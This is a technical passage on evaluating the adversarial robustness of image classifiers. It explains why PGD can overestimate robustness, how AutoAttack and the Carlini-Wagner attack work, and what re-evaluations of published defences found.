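
Suppose the loss is highest when some pixel value is 3 above the original, and the step size α is 2. Starting from the original image, the attack moves the pixel to 2 above the original, then 4, then back to 2, and never reaches 3. With a smaller α, the attack would get closer, but it would need more steps to cross the permitted region and would be more likely to end at a minor peak in the loss near the start.

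PGD also doesn't adjust its step size α to the number of steps available or to whether the loss is still rising. When Croce and Hein ran it for 1,000 steps with a range of step sizes, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

The best step size also differs between models. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness with three step sizes, using 100 steps and five restarts, which are separate runs from different random starting points. Three of their CIFAR-10 models show how much the choice can matter:

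| Defence | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting the network's hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 0.26% |
| PGD training | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |

The hidden-space defence looks 15 points more robust than Jacobian regularisation with the smallest step size and 5 points less robust with the largest, though neither network has any meaningful robustness. The measured robustness of the PGD-trained network varies by less than two points, so someone who chose a step size by testing it on an adversarially trained network would have little warning of how badly it could fail on other networks.

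### Gradients that round to zero

PGD normally increases the cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein write the input gradient of this loss as

input gradient = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of p_i·∇z_i

where ∇z_i is the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixels. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so the whole gradient is tiny. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't matter to an ℓ∞ attack, which uses only the sign of each entry. But networks usually run in single precision, a 32-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about 1.4 × 10^−45. Anything much smaller becomes zero, and zero has no sign to follow.

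Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image's correct class a logit 100 higher than the wrong class's. If, for some pixel, the derivative of the correct logit is −0.01 and that of the wrong logit is 0.01, brightening the pixel helps the attacker. Dividing both logits by 100 changes no predictions.

| | Margin of 100 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wrong class | 3.7 × 10^−44 | 0.269 |
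| Derivatives of the two logits | −0.01 and 0.01 | −0.0001 and 0.0001 |
| Exact gradient of the loss | 7.4 × 10^−46 | 5.4 × 10^−5 |
| Gradient in single precision | 0 | 5.4 × 10^−5 |
| PGD's next step for this pixel | none | up by α |

With the margin of 100, p_y rounds to exactly 1, so the first term of the formula is zero. The second term is 3.7 × 10^−44 times 0.01, which also rounds to zero, so the pixel doesn't move, however many steps the attack takes. The first term is already zero at a margin of about 17, and from there each step is computed only to raise the wrong logit, without accounting for the correct one.

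Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, and on copies of it with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling the logits was enough for PGD to expose the model's weakness.

In a separate comparison, the same model had 78.94% accuracy under PGD at all three step sizes, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.30%. Replacing cross-entropy in the attack with the difference between the highest wrong logit and the correct one lowered this to about 40%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so their own evaluation was nearly right. But anyone else who used a standard PGD test to compare their model with other defences would have wrongly found it more than 30 points more accurate than PGD training.

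The loss function can matter even more. One network, trained with a replacement for the usual softmax cross-entropy loss, had a robust accuracy of 85.7% when PGD maximised cross-entropy, but 0.5% when PGD maximised the difference in logits instead. Averaged over all 43 models, the same change of loss lowered robust accuracy from 54.84% to 50.42% for the best fixed-step version of PGD. Keeping cross-entropy and making the step size adaptive lowered it only to 54.00%. AutoAttack includes both an adaptive step size and a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits.

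### Flat regions beside steep ones

PGD can fail even when its gradients are accurate. Finlay and Oberman warn that the loss of a ReLU network can rise rapidly after a very small change to the image even where the local gradient is small, in which case PGD misses the worst changes. This is a particular risk with a gradient penalty, because it flattens the loss at the training images but does not directly limit the slope a short distance away.

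An invented loss with two pixel values shows how the attack goes wrong. Let δ_1 and δ_2 be the changes to the two values, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale:

loss = 0.1 + 0.001·δ_1 − 0.001·δ_2 + 0.5·max(0, δ_2 − 3)

The last term is a ReLU, which stays at zero until δ_2 exceeds 3. The gradient at the original image is (0.001, −0.001), so a gradient penalty would be close to zero. PGD follows the signs of the gradient, so it raises δ_1, lowers δ_2 and ends at (8, −8) with a loss of 0.116. The loss at (8, 8) is 2.6, which means the correct class has a probability of only 7%. In a classifier with ten classes, another class must then have a higher probability, so the prediction would be wrong.

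A random start helps in this example because it has a 5/16 (31%) chance of putting the second value above 3, and PGD then climbs the steep region. But images have thousands of pixel values. If the steep region began only where ten particular values all exceeded 3, a random start would land in it about once in 110,000 attempts.

Adversarial training partly protects against gradient masking, because any steep region that PGD reaches during training raises the training loss, but it doesn't protect against steep regions that PGD misses. Finlay and Oberman report that their gradient penalty doesn't mask gradients, based on gradient-free attacks and their estimated robustness bound. Gradient-free attacks are the right kind of test, but the claim rests on their own evaluation.

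The k-winners-take-all design, whose output jumps as units switch on and off, is an extreme case. Croce and Hein measured 34 to 36% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy, depending on the step size, and 18.5% under AutoAttack. A longer run of AutoAttack's gradient-free component reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so even 18.5% was far too high an estimate of the model's robustness.

### Randomised defences

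Some defences add randomness when they classify an image, for instance by deleting random pixels and reconstructing them, so the input gradient changes every time the attack computes it. Suppose the average gradient for a pixel is 0.01, and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single gradient has the correct sign 58% of the time. After ten steps of size 2, the pixel has moved only about 3 in the right direction on average, because the wrong steps cancel most of the right ones. If the attack averages 20 gradients before each step, the sign is correct 81% of the time, and ten steps are usually enough to reach the perturbation limit of 8.

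Croce and Hein used this remedy, known as expectation over transformation, averaging 20 gradients per step. They also classified each attacked image five times, because a randomised network may get it wrong once and right the next time. Under AutoAttack with these changes, the accuracy of a randomised ensemble fell from a reported 51.5% to 45.6%. The accuracy of a defence that combines adversarial training with random reconstruction of the image fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. The second defence therefore had slightly higher reported accuracy than the first, but was 19 points less accurate under the stronger attack. Averaging the gradients accounts for only part of these reductions, since AutoAttack also differs from PGD in other ways.

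Plain PGD is especially misleading when only one of the defences is random. The attack gets a usable gradient from the deterministic network and a noisy one from the random network, even though it takes the same number of steps against both.

### Training and testing with the same attack

A network can learn to resist only the kind of attack used in its training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) cites earlier ImageNet experiments in which training on one-step attacks protected a network against other one-step attacks but not against multi-step ones. In catastrophic overfitting, the same failure appears suddenly during training.

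In principle, PGD training has this problem too. If training and testing both use ten PGD steps of size 2 with cross-entropy, the test measures how well the network does on the exact task it trained on. This would favour adversarial training over a gradient penalty, which never trains on PGD examples.

The FastAT results suggest that the advantage is small. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of PGD training have the smallest differences between accuracy under PGD-50 and under AutoAttack, while each of the other 19 methods has a difference of more than 4.4 points. Training against a strong attack seems to make it harder for a network to defeat the attack without becoming robust. But this can still happen, as in the TRADES runs where the less robust network scored higher under PGD.

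The worst example is ELLE's collapsed CIFAR-10 run, where the network scored about 3% under AutoAttack but must have scored at least 37% under PGD-50. On PGD-50 alone, it would have looked weak but still useful.

### The history of logit pairing

Several of these problems came together in 2018, when a group of penalties appeared to match or beat adversarial training. Kannan and colleagues proposed three of them:

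- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits for an image and for its adversarial counterpart. It still needs an attack during training.
- Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two randomly chosen unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes.
- Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits.

Clean pairing and squeezing need no attack during training, only random noise added to the images, so they take much less computation than adversarial training. Clean pairing began as a control experiment to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the adversarial images. It surprised Kannan and colleagues by making networks highly robust on two datasets, according to their tests. They suggested that it worked by discouraging overconfident predictions.

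Kannan and colleagues made the most striking claim. They reported that adversarial pairing reached 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training, against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class at ε = 16/255. They had tried eight kinds of attack, but none with more than ten steps.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the public version of the ImageNet model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). Raising the number of PGD steps from the code's default of 20 to 100 reduced the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%. PGD needed more steps than on an undefended network but eventually succeeded about as often.

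Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 27.9% and 0.6% figures may therefore come from different networks. Engstrom and colleagues also pointed to weaknesses in the training method. It applied the ordinary loss to unaltered images, and its training attack aimed for a chosen wrong class instead of maximising the loss.

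Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) then tested all three penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained most of the networks themselves, because Kannan and colleagues hadn't released models for clean pairing or squeezing. They searched over step sizes and numbers of steps, and repeated the strongest attack from many random starts. In the last column below, an image counts as robust only if every restart failed.

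| Dataset | Defence | PGD, default settings | PGD, strongest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% |
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial logit pairing, public model | 31.8% | 3.6% |
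| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial training | 25.5% | 16.3% |

The ranking reverses on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the default attack used ten steps of size 2, and the strongest used 400 steps of size 4 with 100 restarts. Even adversarial training has low accuracy, partly because ε was 16/255, twice the usual limit. The Tiny-ImageNet comparison is less controlled, because the public model had started from full ImageNet training and the adversarially trained one hadn't.

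Better step settings and restarts both made PGD stronger. On MNIST, changing from 40 steps of size 2.55 to 200 steps of size 50 lowered logit squeezing's accuracy under attack from 70.6% to 39.0% in a single run, and 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%. Plots of the loss around individual images showed that this happened because the penalties had created many separate peaks, and for some images PGD reached a high loss only from a few starting points. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, a single run misses the adversarial example 99.9% of the time, while 10,000 runs all miss it about once in 20,000 attempts.

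Estimated gradients can lead an attack to the wrong peak of the loss as easily as exact ones. Mosbach and colleagues also tried the attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries, which had broken PixelDefend. With one restart, it left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST, while the strongest PGD attack reduced accuracy to 5.0%.

Adversarial pairing did better than the two penalties that need less computation. When half the images in each training batch were unaltered, adding adversarial pairing to adversarial training raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 1.7 points on MNIST, 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. When all the training images were adversarial, the changes were −2.3, −0.3 and +0.2 points. The penalty therefore seems to make up for training on too few adversarial images and to add little to full adversarial training. The gains are uncertain because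 each result comes from one network and 1,000 test images. Mosbach and colleagues also leave open whether the gains are real or come from a distorted loss surface.

More steps and restarts were enough for PGD to expose the weakness of logit-pairing models. But 50 steps didn't reveal SSAT's weakness, and no number of steps helps when the gradient has rounded to zero.

### What PGD is still useful for

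Low accuracy under PGD is conclusive evidence that a network lacks robustness, and only high accuracy needs confirming with a stronger attack. This makes PGD a good way to monitor training, as does its speed. PGD-10 takes 20 passes per image, whereas AutoAttack's gradient-free component alone can take 5,000 forward passes on an image that withstands the attack. A sudden drop in PGD-10 accuracy is enough reason to stop or repair the run, but the network may still have lost robustness if that accuracy stays level or rises.

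PGD is also useful for plotting accuracy against ε, which requires attacking the same images many times. Engstrom and colleagues did this for the logit-pairing model and an undefended one, from ε = 0 to 16/255. A plot is more informative than accuracy at a single ε because, as Finlay and Oberman note, an image may have no adversarial example within ε but several just outside it. Two defences with 50% accuracy at 8/255 might have 40% and 10% at 10/255, which matters to a user who isn't sure of the attacker's exact limit.

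When accuracy is plotted against ε, the PGD step size has to grow with ε. Ten steps of size 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20/255, so an attack at ε = 32/255 couldn't get from the original image to the edge of the permitted region. The defence would then look more robust at large ε than it is. Running AutoAttack at two or three points along the curve shows how much PGD overestimates each defence's robustness, and whether the errors are similar enough for the two curves to be compared.

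## Attacking every model with AutoAttack and the Carlini-Wagner attack

AutoAttack runs four attacks on a model and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein chose attacks that fail on different kinds of model and fixed every setting in advance. The user supplies only the model, the images, the norm and ε, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing a poor step size for one of the defences.

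### Auto-PGD and its step-halving rule

Auto-PGD (APGD) is PGD with a step size that shrinks when progress stalls. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can move a pixel value from one edge of the permitted range to the other. Each update combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous update.

In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each of these checkpoints it halves the step size if either condition holds:

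- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't risen since then.

At the first checkpoint, for example, APGD keeps its step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss and the highest loss has risen. Whenever it halves the step size, it returns to the altered image with the highest loss so far. The long first stage explores the permitted region, and the shorter later stages refine the best image found.

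With a step size of 2, a pixel value can jump back and forth between 2 and 4 above the original when the loss is highest at 3. At most half of those jumps raise the loss, so APGD would cut the step size to 1, and the pixel could then reach 3.

AutoAttack first runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss. With that loss, APGD was stronger than the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. But a better step size doesn't help when the gradient has rounded to zero. On the model by Atzmon and colleagues, where this happens, APGD left accuracy at 78.94%, the same as PGD.

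### Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss

AutoAttack's second run of APGD replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss. In its basic form, this is

DLR loss = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative while the model classifies the image correctly and positive once it doesn't.

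For the invented cat picture with logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0, the DLR loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. If someone multiplies all the logits by 10, it is −(20 − 10)/(20 − 0), which is still −0.5. Any positive factor k cancels in the same way:

−(k·z_y − k·z_i) / (k·z_π1 − k·z_π3) = −(z_y − z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged, because the formula contains only differences. A defence therefore can't defeat this loss just by making its logits larger. An extreme rescaling could in principle still mask the gradient of the margin loss, which is the numerator alone.

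AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which pushes the image towards a particular wrong class t:

targeted DLR loss = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator has to change because the old one can cancel the numerator. If the correct class has the largest logit and t has the third-largest, the old denominator would make the loss exactly −1 for any pixel values, so the gradient would be zero. The new denominator requires at least four classes.

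APGD takes 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

Trying each target separately makes a large difference on some models. Croce and Hein compared this targeted attack with five untargeted runs on 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the targeted attack was stronger on 35. For one variant of adversarial training, it lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

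### FAB and Square Attack

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and estimates how far away it is. For an ℓ∞ attacker, the estimate is

distance ≈ (z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_t‖_1

If the logits differ by 1 and the ℓ1 norm in the denominator is 50, the boundary is about 0.02 away, or 5/255. FAB moves to the estimated boundary, recalculates because the real boundary is curved, and pulls the result back towards the original image. It keeps the closest misclassified image it finds. Rescaling the logits leaves the estimate unchanged, and the attack never computes a softmax, so it can succeed where cross-entropy gives a zero gradient. AutoAttack runs FAB for 100 steps towards each of the same nine targets. The untargeted version needs the gradient of every logit at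 every step, which takes too much computation and memory with 1,000 classes.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients. It changes the pixel values in a randomly placed square, queries the model, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start large and shrink on a schedule. AutoAttack runs it once, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

Four of the CIFAR-10 models tested by Croce and Hein show why the combination is useful. Each figure is the accuracy that remained after the attack:

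| Defence | APGD on cross-entropy | Targeted APGD on DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

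On the PGD-trained network, accuracies under the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other, and accuracy under Square Attack is about nine points higher. On each of the other models, at least one attack misses most of the adversarial examples that another finds. FAB left the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%.

Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it has less information to work with and should normally be the weakest attack. When it beats the gradient-based attacks, as in the last row, the gradients are probably misleading. MNIST is an exception, since Square Attack was the strongest part of AutoAttack there even against ordinary PGD training. It left 88.56% accuracy, compared with 90.57% for either version of APGD.

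### The worst case for each image

AutoAttack combines the results image by image. In this invented example, "right" means that the model still classifies the image correctly after the attack:

| Image | APGD on cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | FAB | Square Attack | Counts as robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | no |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | right | no |
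| 4 | right | right | wrong | right | no |
| 5 | right | right | right | wrong | no |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

The result, 20%, is half of what the best single attack gives. In practice, the difference is usually smaller. For one model trained with bilateral adversarial training, which perturbs both images and labels, accuracy was 31.19% under FAB alone and 29.35% under all four attacks together.

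### The Carlini-Wagner attack

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one ε, while the Carlini-Wagner attack estimates the smallest change that makes the model misclassify each image, which gives robust accuracy at every ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) used the attack against defensive distillation, which was reported to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image. Earlier attacks had failed because distillation raised the average size of the logits from 5.8 to 482, which made the gradients they relied on round to zero.

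For an ℓ2 attacker and a target class t, the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖_2² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( highest logit other than z_t − z_t, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small. The margin term f is positive until the target class has the highest logit. With κ = 0, f stays at zero after that, so the attack stops near the decision boundary. A larger κ produces adversarial examples that the model misclassifies with more confidence. If any misclassification counts as a success, f becomes max(z_y − highest wrong logit, −κ), where z_y is the logit of the correct class.

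Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices for f and found that cross-entropy, the usual choice at the time, was the worst. Its gradient grows exponentially from the original image to the boundary. In their tests it averaged 2^−20 at the original image and 2^−1 at the nearest adversarial example, a factor of about half a million. A constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large by the end. The margin changes at a much steadier rate.

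The altered pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after each step interferes with optimisers such as Adam that remember earlier steps. The attack therefore replaces each pixel value by a new variable w_i:

x_i + δ_i = (tanh(w_i) + 1) / 2

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so Adam can update w without constraints and the image stays valid. For example, the pixel value is 0.12 when w_i is −1, 0.5 when w_i is 0, and 0.98 when w_i is 2.

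The constant c sets the weight of the margin term relative to the distance term. Suppose the margin of an image is 1 and falls by 4 for each unit of distance d, so the boundary is 0.25 away. Before the boundary, the attack minimises d² + c·(1 − 4d), which is lowest at d = 2c. The attack therefore stops at 0.1 and fails when c = 0.05, but just reaches the boundary when c = 0.125. A much larger c also works in this example, but on a real network it makes the first steps reduce the margin as fast as possible regardless of distance, so the attack often ends at an adversarial example farther away than necessary.

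The best c is usually the smallest one that succeeds. Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search, trying 20 values of c and running 10,000 steps of Adam for each. For 70% of images, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and for 98% the distance was within 30%.

### From distances to robust accuracy

An image is robust at ε if its smallest successful change is larger than ε. Suppose the attack finds minimum ℓ2 distances of 0, 0.21, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.90 for five images, where 0 means that the model already gets the unaltered image wrong. Counting the distances above each ε gives the whole curve:

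| ε | Distances above ε | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 1.00 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

If the attack finds no adversarial example for an image, that image's distance counts as infinite. The true minimum distance may be smaller than the one the attack found, so these accuracies are upper bounds too.

Distances can also reveal small effects. Distillation didn't stop the attack, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the mean distance to the easiest wrong class from 0.17 to 0.36. Both means are below the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so a test at only that limit might show little difference.

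### What papers mean by "CW"

Many papers measure "CW" accuracy with PGD on the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. This attack uses Carlini and Wagner's margin but not their search over c or their change of variables, and it limits the perturbation to a fixed ε, usually in the ℓ∞ norm, instead of minimising its size. If a paper gives an ℓ∞ limit and a number of PGD steps for its "CW" attack, the attack is almost certainly this version.

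The full Carlini-Wagner attack suits the ℓ2 norm. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, it caused errors with a mean ℓ2 perturbation of 0.17 when targeting the easiest wrong class, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats decision boundaries as flat.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is less useful in the ℓ∞ norm, which depends only on the largest change to any pixel value. Gradient descent therefore alternates between reducing one change and letting another grow. Carlini and Wagner avoid this by penalising every change above a threshold τ, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth after each success. Reaching 8/255 takes 33 reductions. On the same CIFAR-10 network, their attack gave a mean distance of 0.0092 for the easiest class, while a simple iterative sign-gradient attack, close to PGD, found errors at 0.0078 and ran about ten times as fast. PGD on the margin loss is therefore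 the more practical choice for ℓ∞.

PGD on the margin loss can't replace AutoAttack. Against a second network trained with bilateral adversarial training, its best fixed-step version left 56.71% accuracy, while AutoAttack left 26.93%.

### Running the attacks

A comparison of two or more defences can follow these steps:

1. Put every network in evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its running averages. Feed it pixel values from 0 to 1 and do any further scaling inside the model. Otherwise ε may mean different things for different defences.
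2. Classify the same images twice. If the outputs match, use the standard version of AutoAttack. If they differ, the defence is random and needs the modified version described below. Record the software version and the exact ε.
3. Use the same images for every model, preferably all 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein used 1,000 for ImageNet.
4. Run the attacks in the standard order, with APGD on cross-entropy first, then targeted APGD, FAB and Square Attack. Each attack only needs to run on the images that survived the earlier ones. Apart from random variation, the order changes the running time but not the final accuracy.
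5. Save every adversarial image, along with the name of the attack that produced it.
6. Check each saved image independently of the attack code. Confirm that it lies within ε and in the valid pixel range, and that the model still misclassifies it.
7. Test each model on the images that fooled the other models. This takes one forward pass per image, and any new error counts.
8. If the threat model uses the ℓ2 norm, run the full Carlini-Wagner attack as well, on at least 1,000 images, and save the distances.

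The check in step 6 should include rounding, because real image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. With ε = 8/255, rounding can't push a pixel value past the limit. Some papers use ε = 0.031, which is 7.9 on the 0–255 scale, so a change of 7.7 would round up to 8 and exceed the limit. In the ℓ2 norm, rounding all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change the distance by up to 0.11, which is large when ε is 0.5. Rounding can also undo a successful attack, so that the model classifies the image correctly again. Carlini and Wagner restored the attack in such cases by changing one pixel value at a time, and this never failed in their experiments.

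Carlini and Wagner also recommend the transfer test in step 7, using examples with a large κ, since an example that one model misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to be misclassified by another. Examples built on an undefended network were enough to break defensive distillation.

### What each part costs and adds

Melis, Scionis and colleagues, in *Less Is More?*, measured the contribution of each part on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using one RTX A6000 GPU. The table follows two of their models at ε = 8/255, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 and a sparse ResNet-18 that relies on gradient masking:

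| Attacks run so far | WideResNet: accuracy | WideResNet: seconds | Masked ResNet: accuracy | Masked ResNet: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 71.4% | 73 | 34.4% | 21 |
| + targeted APGD | 67.8% | 556 | 23.3% | 197 |
| + FAB | 67.8% | 1,257 | 23.3% | 362 |
| + Square Attack | 67.8% | 2,452 | 13.7% | 693 |

On the WideResNet, FAB and Square Attack took 77% of the time and caused no further misclassifications. The result was nearly the same for two other adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra computation isn't worthwhile for models without gradient masking.

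That advice is hard to apply in a comparison, where nobody knows beforehand which models mask their gradients. Leaving out Square Attack here would have raised the masked network's measured accuracy by almost ten points and left the WideResNet's unchanged. Both models therefore need to be tested with all four attacks. If Square Attack breaks many images that the other attacks did not, the final accuracy is probably still too high, and the defence needs further testing.

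At these speeds, attacking all 10,000 test images would take about 6.8 hours for the WideResNet, or 68 hours for two defences with five training runs each. More robust models take longer because more images go through all four attacks.

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Running it with 20 values of c and 10,000 steps for each requires 400,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack averaged 6,683 on the WideResNet. Using 1,000 steps instead would reduce the computation by 90%, and Adam usually comes within 5% of its final result by then. The attack may find few new errors on a sound model, since FAB is designed for the same goal and added almost nothing. Its main benefit is that it gives a curve of accuracy against ε.

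Weaker attacks may be enough for broad surveys. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the robustness of 326 ImageNet models with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and report that a check with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions. A survey of hundreds of models can still show the right overall patterns when the results for a few models are badly wrong, but errors that large would make a comparison of two defences unreliable.

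### The re-evaluation of over 50 models

Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers with AutoAttack. They used the original networks where they could get them and retrained others from published code. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their papers reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

Their results allow a rough comparison of defences with and without adversarial training. The comparison is simplest for the 28 deterministic CIFAR-10 models tested in the ℓ∞ norm at ε = 8/255 or 0.031. Judging by the original papers, 20 of these models used some form of adversarial training. The mean claimed accuracy of those 20 was 54.3%, but their mean accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.0%. The median fall was only 4.0 points, so most of the claims were moderately too high and a few were far too high.

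The five largest falls in this group, from 23 to 40 points, were all in variants that change how training generates adversarial examples or labels. None of the other 15 networks fell by more than 12 points. The five also had the highest clean accuracy of the 20, between 89.98% and 92.82%, so a claim to have nearly escaped the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness deserves an especially careful test. High clean accuracy isn't itself evidence against a defence, though, and newer networks combine it with real robustness.

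The remaining eight models include the regularisation-based and architectural defences:

| Defence | Adversarial training | Claimed | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularisation (LLR) | no | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Curvature regularisation (CURE), WideResNet-28-10 | no | 41.4% | 38.50% |
| Curvature regularisation (CURE), ResNet-18 | no | 36.3% | 33.70% |
| Jacobian regularisation | no | 15.5% | 0.26% |
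| Replacement for softmax cross-entropy | no | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Restricting the network's hidden space | not stated | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Controlling the network's level sets (Atzmon and colleagues) | not stated | 43.17% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all (architectural) | not stated | 52.4% | 18.50% |

The four regularisation results are too mixed to support a general verdict. Curvature regularisation (CURE) and local-linearity regularisation (LLR) held up at least as well as typical adversarial training, while the Jacobian penalty left almost no robustness. This may be because CURE and LLR control the loss some distance from the image, whereas a Jacobian penalty controls slopes only at the image itself, but this is only a guess because there were only one or two networks per method.

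The quality of the original test also matters. The LLR figure came from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, far more than most papers use, and was the only one of the 49 figures that AutoAttack didn't lower.

A few defences appear both with and without adversarial training. The replacement for softmax cross-entropy had 43.48% robust accuracy with adversarial training and 0% without it, although the two networks also differed in depth. An ensemble of three networks trained to make diverse predictions had at most 1.02% robust accuracy with or without adversarial training at the smaller ε of 0.02, compared with claims of 34.0% and 30.4%. For random deletion and reconstruction of pixels, the version without adversarial training fell from a claimed 40.8% to 18.2%, about eight points below the adversarially trained version.

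The 35 papers aren't a random sample, because some researchers didn't reply or couldn't provide a model. Some of the claimed figures also came from only part of the test set, but neither problem could explain a fall of 30 points.

### Where AutoAttack is less reliable

Random models need a modified version of AutoAttack. Croce and Hein average gradients, classify each attacked image several times, and leave out FAB, because it stops on or just past the decision boundary, where a slight change in the network undoes the error. They average Square Attack's loss over 20 forward passes and limit it to 1,000 steps to save time. APGD on cross-entropy was the strongest attack on most of the random models, because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class after the first error.

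Defences with non-differentiable parts, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image before classification, are harder to test because the gradient may be zero or undefined. APGD and FAB then have no useful direction to follow, so the whole test depends on Square Attack, and its 5,000 queries may not be enough. AutoAttack runs it on a schedule meant for 10,000 queries, so the run ends before the squares reach their smallest sizes. Raising the limit to 10,000 and adding restarts is an easy first improvement, as it was for the k-winners-take-all network, but an attack written for the particular defence is usually better.

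The strength of AutoAttack may also depend on image resolution, because its budget is fixed. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but Square Attack still gets 5,000 queries. In tests of two ResNet-50 models from the same software library, Square Attack alone left accuracy 8.9 points higher than all four attacks together on CIFAR-10, and 19.2 points higher on ImageNet. The two models also faced different values of ε, so resolution may not be the only reason for the larger difference on ImageNet. If it is part of the reason, Square Attack gives less protection against gradient masking on large images.

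The meaning of ε also changes with resolution. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, while changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives 1.74. Carlini and Wagner needed a mean change of only about 1/255 to fool an undefended ImageNet network. Robust accuracies at different resolutions are therefore not comparable, even at the same ε.

### How much stronger attacks still find

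On one MNIST model, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. The model's robust accuracy was 93.96% under AutoAttack, and a certified method proved that its true robust accuracy was at least 93.32%. The model had been trained to make such proofs possible, so the gap between the two figures may be larger for other models.

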